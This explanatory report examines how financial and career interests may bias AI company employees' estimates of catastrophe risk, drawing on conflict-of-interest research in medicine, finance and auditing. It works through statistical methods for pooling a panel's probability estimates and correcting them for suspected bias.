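Companies' present rules are harder to establish. In its *FLI AI Safety Index 2025 Survey* (2025), the Future of Life Institute asked developers whether their agreements could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. Companies could answer that they had no such clauses, had clauses that limit only public statements, had clauses they promised never to enforce, or enforced such clauses. These differences matter to an assessor because an employee whose agreement limits only public statements could speak freely to a regulator but not to a newspaper. When asked about its whistleblowing policy, Anthropic referred to a public web page and said it expected to share more soon.

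California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible person in the company. The protected employees are those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The act gives little protection to an engineer who tells a journalist or a survey researcher that she puts the risk at 20%, because she is giving an opinion rather than reporting a specific danger, and the act doesn't cover reports to journalists or researchers.

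Some employees speak out despite the financial loss. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He accused the two companies of racing recklessly to build systems they cannot control and, the Los Angeles Times reports, of playing down how powerful those systems could become. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he gave up shares he would have received by staying, whereas Kokotajlo risked losing shares he had already earned.

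Both cases are evidence against the idea that everyone who warns about AI is helping to sell it. But a sacrifice is better evidence that someone is sincere than that they are right. A person who resigns in public also soon acquires new interests. For example, someone who becomes known for a warning can lose standing by softening it later.

### Outsiders have interests too

Academics compete for grants and attention, which can push their risk estimates either way. A researcher who studies extinction gains if people take that risk seriously, while one who studies biased hiring software may lose funding to extinction research. Campaigners raise money by warning of danger. Outside evaluators get more work when models look dangerous, but they also have a reason not to be too harsh, because they need companies to keep giving them access. Funders can have a stake as well. Commonwealth Bank of Australia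 paid for the Delphi study and reviewed its design, though Saeri and colleagues say it had no influence on the data or the analysis.

The people who run the surveys disagree along similar lines. O'Donovan and colleagues, who work in a university department that studies science and society, describe AI Impacts as an organisation focused on existential risk and criticise it for asking researchers to forecast. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that its own methods are stronger, and cites its response rate of 15% against 4% for O'Donovan's team. O'Donovan's team gives its rate as 7.6%. Both figures for the team's survey are correct, and each side chose the one that helped it. Of the 99,516 invitations, 7,595 led to someone starting the survey (7.6%) and 4,260 led to answers that reached the final analysis (4%).

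AI Impacts also argues that it has little reason to slant its results to please funders, because money for this work has been easy to find. That addresses deliberate slanting but not shared beliefs, since funders and surveyors may both have entered the field because they were worried about AI. Its better defence is that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had thought little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines still gave a median of 5%.

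Selection among outsiders can be extreme when people attend an event because of its topic. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment fell in the 40–60% range. The median among AI researchers asked a similar question in 2023 was 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to self-selection, along with differences in wording and timing. The effect of knowledge is also hard to separate from selection. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts least familiar with safety research are the least concerned. This may be because reading the research makes people more concerned, or because only people who are already concerned read it.

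### Direction by question

An employee's interests can favour a low answer to one question and a high answer to the next:

| Question | Answer that her interests probably favour |
|---|---|
| Will our next model cause a catastrophe after release? | Unlikely: equity, schedule and loyalty all point this way |
| Will AI from any company cause one this century? | Unclear: publicity and safety budgets favour a high answer, fear of regulation a low one |
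| How dangerous are a rival's freely downloadable models? | Very: strict rules would burden the rival |
| How well do the safeguards that her team built work? | Well |
| How soon will AI do most research by itself? | Soon: the company's value depends on it |

Portfolio reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The executives may be promoting their companies, or they may have seen models that the panel has not.

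An assessor therefore can't tell from the employer's name alone which way A's and B's interests push their estimates. If the estimates cover only catastrophes involving their own company's model, their interests probably pull both estimates down. If a catastrophe involving any developer's model would count, the assessor also needs to know which team each of them works on, what shares they hold and what they have already said in public.

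## How far do interests move expert judgement where it has been measured?

An assessor who knows in which direction employee B's interests shift B's estimate also needs to know how far they shift it. Nobody has measured this for employees of AI developers, but researchers have measured it in drug trials, drug approvals, share recommendations, energy forecasts and auditing.

Most of these studies compare people who have a stake in the outcome with people who don't. A gap between the two groups' judgements could come from the stake itself, from differences in who chose to take the job or the money, or from one group knowing more.

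### Who paid for the research

Medicine has the most evidence. In Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that each compared company-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the company's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies of a product found that it worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of the company-funded ones did.

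Sloppy methods don't explain the gap. Company-funded studies did as well as others on the standard checks, such as how they randomised patients and whether they lost track of any, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. But a company can pass these checks and still favour its product, for example by comparing it with a weak rival. The gap could also have an innocent explanation, since companies may pay mostly for trials of drugs that already look promising. The main weakness of the evidence is that companies and independent funders choose different things to test.

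In six papers that checked whether a study's conclusions agreed with its own results, agreement was less common in company-funded studies (a ratio of 0.83, with an interval of 0.70 to 0.98). This is one of the smaller findings, but it can't be explained by companies testing more promising drugs, because a promising drug would improve the results without making the conclusions disagree with them.

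Newer trials show a similar pattern. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with at least some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those with mixed funding, so the odds of a favourable result were 2.9 times as high when industry was the only funder. Both percentages are likely to be higher than for trials in general, because every trial in the sample had industry money and trials that find a drug works probably get cited more.

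The effect can be far larger when authors only interpret existing evidence. *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) covered 106 review articles published between 1980 and 1995. Authors with ties to the tobacco industry were 88 times more likely than others to conclude that passive smoking is not harmful, according to the British Medical Journal's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*. That figure is an odds ratio, so if one in ten of the unaffiliated reviews had called passive smoking harmless, about nine in ten of the affiliated ones would have.

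Very few of the reviews were systematic, so most authors could choose which studies to discuss. Most readers could not allow for the bias, because three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them. We can't infer from the odds ratio of 88 how many scientists' views the tobacco industry changed, because the industry could also have looked for scientists who already doubted the danger and paid them to write.

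### Votes on new drugs

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions about drugs and records the members' financial ties. Pham-Kanter (2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Members whose only ties were to the company seeking approval had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties (p = 0.03). If a member with no ties had a 50% chance of voting for the company, a member with ties only to that company would have a chance of about 60%.

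FDA advisory committee members with ties to both the company and its competitors voted much like those with no ties (odds ratio 1.16, p = 0.48). This may be because someone paid by several rivals has less to gain from any one of them winning. The Milbank Memorial Fund's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) reports that members who received honoraria from both sides had lower odds of voting for the company than members with no ties.

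The evidence for a difference between exclusive and shared ties is weaker than it sounds. Only one of the two effects is statistically significant, but that doesn't make the difference between them significant. The published p-values imply standard errors of about 0.18 and 0.21 for the two log-odds, which differ by 0.25. If the two true effects were equal, a gap at least that large would still appear more than a third of the time.

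The effect was largest for members who sat on an advisory board for that company alone. Their odds of voting in its favour were about five times those of members without ties (odds ratio 4.97, p = 0.005). Serving on an advisory board probably creates loyalty as well as income, but companies also pick advisers who like their products. Because the study looked at many types of tie, its largest estimate is probably somewhat too high.

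Two earlier and smaller studies had found no significant link between ties and votes, and later work has not settled the matter. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Riskind, 2019) found a weak positive link between conflicts and votes for approval when it used the FDA's own narrow measure of a conflict, and a negative link when it used a broader one. Members' expertise predicted their votes better than their ties did. After a law effectively excluded members with conflicts, average expertise fell sharply and votes for approval went up.

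In the newest review, *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand examined 18 studies and found the evidence on members' votes mixed. The evidence is much more consistent for members of the public who speak at these meetings. Speakers with financial ties had 3.0 to 6.1 times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Unlike committee members, speakers choose for themselves whether to attend, so selection may explain much of this. An AI company's employee who volunteers for a panel is in some ways more like these speakers than like a committee member.

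### Analysts whose banks sold the shares

In medicine it's hard to rule out that the interested side knew more. This is easier with investment advice, because later share prices show who was right. When a company first sells shares to the public, a bank called the underwriter arranges the sale, and the bank's own analysts then advise investors on whether to buy. These analysts are employees whose pay can depend partly on how much they help the bank win such business. They may also have learned a lot about the company while preparing the sale.

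Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), studied 391 companies that first sold shares in 1990 and 1991. US rules barred underwriters from commenting for the first 25 days. In the month after that, the lead underwriters' analysts issued 50% more "buy" recommendations than analysts at other firms. The shares they recommended did worse than other analysts' picks by more than 50 percentage points over two years, which suggests that the extra recommendations didn't come from better information.

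Some of that gap opened before the recommendations, since the two years start on the day the shares were first sold. Shares that underwriters recommended fell on average in the 30 days before the recommendation, while other analysts' picks rose. This also fits the suspicion that underwriters were trying to prop up their clients' share prices.

Michaely and Womack then compared each bank's recommendations of clients with its recommendations of other companies. At 12 of the 14 brokerage firms, recommended shares did better when the company was not a client, so the bias doesn't come from underwriters employing worse analysts. Selection is harder to rule out, because a company may hire the bank whose analyst already admires it most, and that analyst would be too optimistic even if the fee had no effect on her.

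Investors seem to have been partly aware of the problem. Prices rose by 2.7% when an underwriter's analyst said "buy", and by 4.4% when another analyst did. Michaely and Womack concluded that this discount was too small. In *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter*, Agrawal and Chen (2008) also found that conflicts made analysts optimistic, especially in the stock market bubble of the late 1990s. But in their data investors discounted the advice properly, and shares did no worse over the following year when the analyst's conflict was larger. The two studies may disagree because Agrawal and Chen looked at revised recommendations, whereas Michaely and Womack looked at newly listed companies, about which investors know least.

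The change in stock recommendations after regulators weakened the interest is better evidence that it mattered. In 2003, ten of the largest Wall Street firms settled with regulators over these conflicts. Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) found in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* that optimistic recommendations became rarer and more informative afterwards. GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, reviewed the research and found that most studies linked the reforms to better recommendations. The reforms may not explain all of the change, because the dot-com bubble had also burst and many firms had moved from five grades of recommendation to three.

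### Forecasts of energy costs

None of these experts gave a probability distribution for an uncertain future quantity, as a member of an AI panel might. *Quantifying the Effects of Expert Selection and Elicitation Design on Experts' Confidence* (Nemet, Diaz Anadon and Verdolini, 2017) is the closest match. It combined 16 elicitations in which 169 experts from companies, universities and the public sector estimated what five energy technologies would cost in 2030.

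Each expert gave three cost estimates: a low one with a 10% chance of being too high (P10), a median (P50), and a high one with a 90% chance of being too high (P90). Nemet and colleagues measured uncertainty as (P90 − P10)/P50, so estimates of 6, 10 and 15 cents would score 0.9. Academics' ranges were about 12% wider than those of private-sector experts, after adjusting for the technology, the region and how the study was run. Most of the difference came from nuclear power, where academics' ranges were about 21% wider.

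A simple theory of self-interest would have industry experts expecting lower costs for the technology they sell. Nemet and colleagues looked at the best-case estimates, and the pattern changed with the technology:

| Technology | Whose best case was more optimistic? |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Academics |
| Carbon capture | Academics (only eight experts, weak evidence) |
| Biofuels | Industry |
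| Solar power | No clear difference |
| Bioelectricity | No clear difference |

Nemet and colleagues attribute this mostly to the experts' work experience. Experts in industry and universities meet different colleagues and work at different stages of a technology's development. Someone who has watched a nuclear project run over budget may well be more pessimistic about nuclear costs than someone who studies reactor designs. This is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. The forecasts were for costs in 2030, so nobody could check which group was closer to the truth. Interests could still have affected both groups.

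The survey method also mattered more than the experts' employers. Experts who answered in person gave ranges 33% wider than those who answered online or by post, a difference almost three times the gap between academics and industry experts. Interviewers may have pushed them to consider more possibilities, or more open-minded experts may have been more willing to be interviewed.

### Assigning the interest at random

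An experimenter can remove selection effects by randomly assigning people to roles with different interests. The groups should start with similar beliefs and knowledge, so if they later disagree by more than chance would explain, the assigned role caused the disagreement.

In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether imagining a company as their client changed the judgement of 139 auditors from one of the four biggest US accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and the other half imagined working for an outside investor. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for the others (p = 0.037), an odds ratio of about 1.5. When the auditors gave their own valuations,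 the groups differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The effect was small, but the interest was also very weak, because no real client would ever see the answers. The auditors also had reason to guard against bias. The consent form had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title, and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction. Auditors with a real client to keep might show a larger bias.

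The experiment with auditors can't show whether they believed their own answers. To test this, Moore and colleagues ran a second experiment with 112 members of the public, most of them in their twenties. Each group of four had a buyer and a seller of an invented company, and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information. The agents first advised their clients openly. Each agent then wrote a valuation that only the experimenter would see, and earned $3 if it came within $3 million of the $14 million value set by a panel of eight professors.

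At this point, sellers' agents gave an average of $17.6 million and buyers' agents $9.8 million, both outside the range that earned the payment. If the agents had been exaggerating on purpose to please their clients, the exaggeration should have disappeared, because an agent on either side who privately thought the company was worth $14 million had nothing to lose by writing that down. The simplest explanation is that the agents' beliefs had moved along with what they said in public. They resemble the employee who honestly believes in a 1% risk after years at the company, rather than the one who believes 5% and reports 1%.

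The agents knew that their role had affected their valuations, but they greatly underestimated how much. Sellers' agents thought it had raised their valuation by $0.89 million, and buyers' agents thought it had lowered theirs by $0.13 million. The two estimates add up to about an eighth of the gap between the groups' valuations. An assessor who asks an employee to estimate her own bias and subtract it should therefore expect the correction to be far too small.

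Money had less influence than one might expect. Some agents leaned towards their clients even though they received a fixed fee and gained nothing from a high or low price. But the experiment had only about nine agents for each combination of role and payment, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay. A third experiment, with another 112 people, used fixed fees throughout and again found a gap, of $16.5 million against $11.3 million. In this experiment, 57% of the agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25% were right.

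Moore and colleagues suggest that people who take in evidence as partisans can't easily go back and read it neutrally. They cite a mock-lawsuit experiment in which Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) assigned people the role of plaintiff or defendant and paid them for accurately predicting the judge's award. Plaintiffs predicted larger awards than defendants did, but the gap was much smaller among people who learned their role only after reading the case. Employees of an AI developer have usually read the evidence as employees from the start, so promising them confidentiality when their estimates are collected may come too late to undo any bias.

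These experiments have limits. A $3 prize may not have motivated much effort, and agents who had just given public advice may have stuck to it to be consistent. Participants also spent only an hour in their roles, while professionals may spend a career in theirs. In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use the term "moral seduction" for their theory of why professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. If they are right, longer exposure should compromise judgement more than an hour in a laboratory does, but the experiments didn't test this.

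### How much carries over to an AI panel

Putting the results on the log-odds scale shows how widely they vary:

| Comparison | Odds ratio | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| FDA members tied to the company and its competitors (Pham-Kanter) | 1.16 (not significant) | 0.15 |
| FDA members tied only to the company (Pham-Kanter) | 1.49 | 0.40 |
| Auditors imagining the company as their client (Moore and colleagues) | 1.5 | 0.43 |
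| Company-funded drug and device studies (Cochrane) | 1.7, if half of independent studies are favourable | 0.55 |
| Public speakers with ties (Gentilini and colleagues) | 3.0 to 6.1 | 1.10 to 1.81 |
| FDA members on the company's advisory board only (Pham-Kanter) | 4.97 | 1.60 |
| Passive-smoking reviewers with tobacco ties (Barnes and Bero) | 88 | 4.48 |

Adjusting employee B's estimate by the ratio in any one row would be unreliable because the result depends so heavily on the row. Her 2% would become 3% with the ratio for exclusive ties and 64% with the one for tobacco. The ratios also measure how often people ended up on one side of a yes-or-no question, not how far their beliefs moved. A slight change of belief can flip many votes if most voters were close to undecided, while a large change might flip hardly any if nearly everyone was already sure.

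The direction of the bias in these studies is more likely to apply to AI risk estimates than its size. In most of the studies it was obvious which answer the paying side wanted, and people with an interest usually leaned towards it. It is similarly obvious which answer a company wants when the question is whether its own next model will cause a catastrophe. The energy studies are a better guide to questions about AI in general, because in them an expert's employer did not reliably predict which way the estimate would lean.

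Even for the first kind of question, the people in these studies differ from A and B. FDA committee members are mostly academics with some outside income, whereas an AI company's employee may depend on one firm for her salary, her shares and most of her friends, which suggests that her interests influence her judgement more strongly. But she may also know things about the model that no outsider does, and of these studies, only the one on share recommendations could test such knowledge against later events. No study has given employees of AI developers and comparable outsiders the same evidence and checked both groups' judgements against a known answer, so none provides a correction factor for A or B.

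## Should an interested expert's estimate count for less, or be corrected?

An assessor without a proven correction factor still has to turn the panel's four estimates into one. She can give A and B less weight than the outsiders, or shift their estimates by the amount she thinks their interests have distorted them. These methods deal with different problems. If a kitchen scale always reads 50 grams light, a cook can add 50 grams and trust it as much as any other scale. If she knows only that it may be wrong in either direction, she can't correct it and should rely on it less.

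### Averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds

The simplest way to combine estimates is the linear pool, a weighted average of the probabilities whose weights add up to one. With equal weights, the panel's estimate is (1 + 2 + 10 + 20)/4 = 8.25%. If each employee counts half as much as an outsider, A and B each get a weight of one sixth, C and D each get one third, and the estimate rises to 10.5%. Murray and colleagues use an equal-weight version in their AI risk models. Their simulation repeatedly picks one expert at random, with equal probability, and takes all its values from that expert's answers.

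The logarithmic pool averages the log-odds instead. The mean of the panel's four log-odds is −3.02, which corresponds to odds of 0.049 and a probability of 4.7%. Taking the fourth root of the product of the four odds gives the same result, so statisticians also call this method the geometric mean of odds. Giving the employees half weight raises the probability to 6.9%. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the method as averaging evidence. If all the experts started from the same probability and updated it correctly, each expert's log-odds equal the starting log-odds plus the evidence that expert has seen, and the pool adds the average of their evidence to the starting log-odds.

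The two pools react very differently to an expert who exaggerates:

| Change to the panel | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.25% | 4.7% |
| A says one in a million instead of 1% | 8.0% | 0.5% |
| D says 90% instead of 20% | 25.8% | 10.7% |

An employee who wants a reassuring result can barely lower the result of a linear pool, because her estimate was already close to zero. In a logarithmic pool, she can cut the result almost tenfold on her own. An alarmist has more effect on the linear pool, where he raises the result by 17.5 percentage points. An assessor who uses the logarithmic pool therefore needs some limit on extreme answers, such as a lowest permitted estimate announced beforehand.

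### Who controls the timing and the question

The logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian. Suppose all four experts learn the same new fact and agree on how strongly it supports each possible outcome. The assessor can pool their old estimates and then update the result, or let each expert update and then pool the new estimates. With an externally Bayesian pool, both orders always give the same answer.

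If an incident is ten times as likely when the catastrophe is coming as when it isn't, observing it multiplies each expert's odds by ten, which adds 2.30 to their log-odds. The average also rises by 2.30, so the logarithmic pool gives 33% whether the assessor pools before or after updating. The linear pool gives 47% if she pools before updating, and 38% if the experts update before she pools. The logarithmic pool gives the same answer in either order only if its weights add up to one, as *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes. Weights that added up to two would count the incident twice.

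Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that without external Bayesianity, someone can influence the group's opinion by choosing when to disclose information. This is a concern with AI developers, who often decide when a test result or an incident becomes known. With a linear pool, a company that disclosed the incident before the experts answered would face an estimate nine points lower than if it had waited, even though everyone ended up with the same facts.

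A different advantage of the linear pool is that its answer doesn't depend on how the question is divided. Suppose the catastrophe could come from either a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and that the two can't both happen. One expert puts the chances at 9% and 1%, and another at 1% and 9%, so both put the total risk at 10%. A linear pool gives 10% whether the assessor pools the totals or the parts. A logarithmic pool also gives 10% if she pools the totals, but if she pools the parts and the chance of no catastrophe, it gives 3.1% for each part and 6.25% in total. Whoever decides how finely to divide the question can therefore change the logarithmic pool's answer. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can avoid both this problem and the one about timing. It also cites critics who think neither matters much, because a pooled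 estimate isn't any single person's belief and needn't behave like one.

Both pools also rely on averaging, which Dietrich and List argue suits experts who have the same information but interpret it differently. If each expert has separate, private evidence, the assessor should add the evidence up. For example, if four doctors each raise their estimate because of a different symptom, their combined estimate should be higher than any one doctor's.

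Adding would be risky for the panel. If all four experts started from 5% and then saw entirely separate evidence, the combined probability would be 3.8%. If they started from 1%, it would be 85%, because A's report of 1% would mean she had seen nothing informative, while B, C and D would each have found independent grounds for alarm. Experts who have discussed their reasons share much of their information, so an average is safer. But it may still underuse what A and B know from confidential tests, since they can't describe those tests to the others.

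### Correcting for bias and allowing for doubt

Lower weights can only move the result towards the other panel members' estimates. If the assessor had asked only A and B, halving both their weights would change nothing, because their shares of the total weight would stay the same. Lower weights also can't raise the result above the average of the outsiders, C and D, even if their estimates are too low as well. Correcting A's and B's estimates doesn't depend on who else is on the panel.

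A simple model covers both methods. It treats each expert's log-odds as a measurement:

report = truth + bias + noise

The "truth" here is the log-odds that an impartial person with all the relevant evidence would give. Bias is the distortion that an expert's interests cause, and noise is everything else that makes people's answers differ. This Bayesian approach treats the experts' opinions as data. As *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes, the assessor multiplies her prior belief in each possible value by the likelihood of hearing these opinions if that value were true.

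The following numbers are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy. The assessor has a flat prior, so she favours no log-odds over any other before hearing the experts. The noise is normally distributed, independent between experts, and has a variance of 1, so a typical expert's odds are wrong by a factor of about 2.7. She thinks working for the developer makes employees understate the odds threefold, which lowers their log-odds by ln 3 = 1.10. She is unsure of that figure, so she gives it a variance of 1 as well. A and B work for the same company, so she assumes they have the same bias.

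The calculation then has five steps:

1. She averages within each group. The employees' mean is (−4.60 − 3.89)/2 = −4.24, and the outsiders' is (−2.20 − 1.39)/2 = −1.79.
2. She adds 1.10 to the employees' mean to remove the expected bias, which gives −3.14. This is the same as raising A's estimate from 1% to 2.9% and B's from 2% to 5.8%.
3. She works out how uncertain each mean is. Averaging two people halves the variance of the noise, so the outsiders' mean has a variance of 0.5. The employees' mean has the same 0.5 from noise, plus 1 from the uncertain bias, which averaging can't reduce because both employees share it. The total is 1.5.
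4. She weights each mean by one divided by its variance, since this gives the smallest possible error. The employees get 0.67 and the outsiders get 2, so the employees' share is 0.67/2.67 = 25%.
5. She combines the means. The result is 0.25 × (−3.14) + 0.75 × (−1.79) = −2.13, which is a probability of 10.6%.

Leaving out step 2, the extra variance in step 3, or both gives the other rows of this table:

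| Treatment of the employees | Their mean log-odds | Their share of the weight | Combined log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias assumed | −4.24 | 50% | −3.02 | 4.7% |
| Correction only | −3.14 | 50% | −2.47 | 7.8% |
| Lower weight only | −4.24 | 25% | −2.40 | 8.3% |
| Both | −3.14 | 25% | −2.13 | 10.6% |

The first row is the logarithmic pool with equal weights. In the second, the assessor is certain that the employees understate the odds exactly threefold. She adds the 1.10 back and gives their estimates as much weight as anyone else's, because a bias of known size doesn't make their reports less informative. In the third, she suspects that their interests bias their estimates but can't tell in which direction. That fits a question about AI in general. The fourth row suits a question about the company's own next model, where the direction of the bias is fairly clear but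 its size isn't.

Correction alone gives 7.8% and lower weight alone gives 8.3%. These results are similar only because the outsiders gave higher estimates than the employees. If outsiders C and D had given the same low estimates as employees A and B, lowering the employees' weight would have had no effect, while the correction would still have raised the result.

Doubt about the bias also makes the final estimate less certain. The model's 95% range is 1.8% to 12% with no bias assumed, and 3.5% to 28% with both adjustments. Reporting only the 10.6% estimate hides that uncertainty.

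In the model, halving the employees' weight would also be justified if A and B had separate biases, each with a variance of 1. Each employee's report would then have a total variance of 2, compared with 1 for an outsider's, so it should get half the outsider's weight. When A and B share a bias, each report should get only a third.

### A hundred employees

If a company's employees all share the same bias, the company achieves very little by responding to doubts about two employees' estimates with estimates from a hundred. The average of n employees' estimates has a variance of 1 + 1/n, where the 1 comes from the shared bias and the 1/n from the noise. The variance falls from 1.5 for two employees to 1.06 for sixteen and 1.01 for a hundred. A single outsider's estimate has a variance of 1, so a hundred employees tell the assessor about as much as one outsider does.

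If the other 98 employees gave answers with the same average log-odds as A and B, an equal-weight logarithmic pool that ignored the bias would fall from 4.7% to 1.5%, because only two of the 102 estimates would come from outsiders. The model with both adjustments would fall only from 10.6% to 9.6%.

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that sources with positively correlated errors are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent sources, and that the upper limits on their combined precision tend to be "remarkably low". On the panel, each employee's report has a variance of 2, half of it from the shared bias, so the errors of any two employees have a correlation of 0.5. The average of even an unlimited number of these reports would have a variance of 1, the same as the average of two employees' reports with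 independent errors.

*Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation* (Kantor, 2019) retells an old joke in which a thousand people estimate the length of the emperor's nose. The average of their estimates may have a tiny standard error even if none of them knows anything about the emperor.

Murray and colleagues use several experts and a structured procedure to limit personal biases, but when experts share a bias, an assessor gains much more by adding people with different interests than by adding more people with the same ones. A third outsider would lower the variance of the panel's combined estimate from 0.375 to 0.27, whereas 98 more employees would lower it only to 0.33. Employees of a rival developer might also help, since they share some of A's and B's interests but would gain nothing from this model's release.

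The size of this effect depends on how uncertain the assessor is about the shared bias. If the variance she assigned to it were 0.25 instead of 1, meaning she thought she knew the distortion to within a factor of about 1.6, a large group of employees could be worth up to four outsiders.

### Medians and trimmed means

Some methods limit the influence of extreme estimates without requiring the assessor to decide who is biased. The median is the middle estimate, or the average of the middle two. For the panel it is (2 + 10)/2 = 6%, and it stays at 6% even if A says one in a million or D says 90%. A trimmed mean discards a fixed number of the highest and lowest estimates and averages the rest. Dropping one from each end of the panel leaves the same middle two, so the trimmed mean is also 6%.

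Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, show when trimming is the best available rule. In their model, each expert receives a private signal that an event is likely or unlikely. Truthful experts report their signals, but up to k others are adversaries who know the right answer, can see everyone else's reports and can coordinate their lies. The assessor doesn't know who the adversaries are or how the truthful experts' errors are related. She wants the rule with the smallest worst-case shortfall relative to a perfectly informed analyst who uses only the truthful reports.

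If the person combining the reports measures her error as the absolute difference between her forecast and the outcome, the best rule is to drop the k highest and k lowest reports and average the rest. This holds only if the share of adversaries on the panel is small enough, and the limit depends on how accurate the truthful experts' signals are. For an event with a prior probability of 50%, Guo and Kong's formula allows up to 37.5% adversaries if each truthful expert's signal is right 80% of the time. If the signals are right only 60% of the time, the limit falls to one adversary in six. On a panel of four, the rule could therefore handle one dishonest employee at 80% accuracy but none at 60%. Beyond the limit, the best rule is to ignore the reports and always give the same answer.

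They also tested their rules on 100 image-recognition programs, plus others that gave false answers. Simple averaging did well when there were few false answers but much worse as they increased. Majority voting held up nearly as well as the best rule, because most of the original 100 were right about any given image. Human experts may be right about AI catastrophe much less often.

Guo and Kong's results are much bleaker when experts report probabilities, as the panel does, rather than just "likely" or "unlikely". In the worst case, a single adversary can make the panel useless. Suppose one truthful expert knows the answer and reports 100%, the adversary reports 0%, and the others know nothing and report 50%. The assessor would see the same set of reports if the truthful expert had said 0% and the adversary 100%, so she can do no better than to estimate 50%. Real panels are rarely this bad,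 since no one on them knows the answer for certain and few interested experts are trying to cause as much error as possible. But the example shows why no formula can detect dishonesty from the estimates alone.

Trimming becomes harmful when the interested group is the majority. Suppose three more employees join the panel and say 1%, 1.5% and 2%. In order, the seven estimates are now 1%, 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2%, 10% and 20%. The median is 2%. A trimmed mean that drops two estimates from each end gives 1.8%, and both outsiders' estimates are among those dropped. An assessor who uses a median or a trimmed mean therefore has to make sure that no group with a common interest makes up most of the panel.

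Guo and Kong also assume that the assessor doesn't know which experts are adversaries. But she usually knows where an expert works, and a rule that ignores this wastes useful information. Research on combining forecasts has only recently begun to deal with such cases. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists biased and strategic experts among the open questions, and *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) describes a growing interest in experts who neglect base rates or lie. For now, the median is a useful check on a balanced panel, but it doesn't replace thinking about who the experts are.

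### What if the correction is wrong?

A company could fairly object that the assessor made up the threefold figure for bias, since the odds ratios found in other fields ranged from 1.16 to 88. The assessor may also have a stake in the result. A regulator whose agency grows when AI looks dangerous may find a large correction reasonable, and a consultant who hopes for more work from the company may prefer none. If the assessor chooses the correction factor after seeing the estimates, she can get almost any answer she wants.

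Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, describe a way to correct an expert's estimates using data instead of guesswork. An analyst collects the expert's past estimates of quantities whose true values are now known, fits a statistical model to the errors, and uses it to adjust the new estimates. They add that this is impossible without such data. For AI catastrophes, the assessor would therefore need the expert's record on other questions.

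Without such a record, the assessor can at least show how much her guess matters through sensitivity analysis, which means repeating a calculation with different assumptions to see which of them change the result. She can start by leaving out each group in turn. Averaged on the log-odds scale, the outsiders' estimates alone give 14.3%, the employees' alone give 1.4%, and all four with equal weights give 4.7%. Leaving the employees out is the extreme case of the bias model, since their weight falls towards zero as uncertainty about their bias grows.

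She can then vary the size of the correction:

| Assumed bias of the employees | Equal weights | Lower weight for employees |
|---|---|---|
| Overstate the odds threefold | 2.7% | 6.4% |
| None | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| Understate twofold | 6.5% | 9.7% |
| Understate threefold | 7.8% | 10.6% |
| Understate tenfold | 13.4% | 13.8% |

Giving employees' estimates less weight makes the result less sensitive to the correction. Between the top and bottom rows, the estimate with equal weights grows about fivefold, while the one that gives employees less weight roughly doubles. An assessor who doubts her correction has a good reason to lower the employees' weight as well.

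A decision-maker may find it more useful to know how large a bias it would take to change the decision. Suppose a regulator will demand further safeguards if the probability exceeds 10%. With equal weights, the estimate reaches 10% if the employees understate the odds 5.2-fold. With the lower weight, a 2.3-fold understatement is enough. People who disagree about employees' honesty can then argue about whether a bias of that size is plausible, which is easier than arguing about the right correction. The regulator has a hard choice here, because both figures are within the range that studies in other fields have found.

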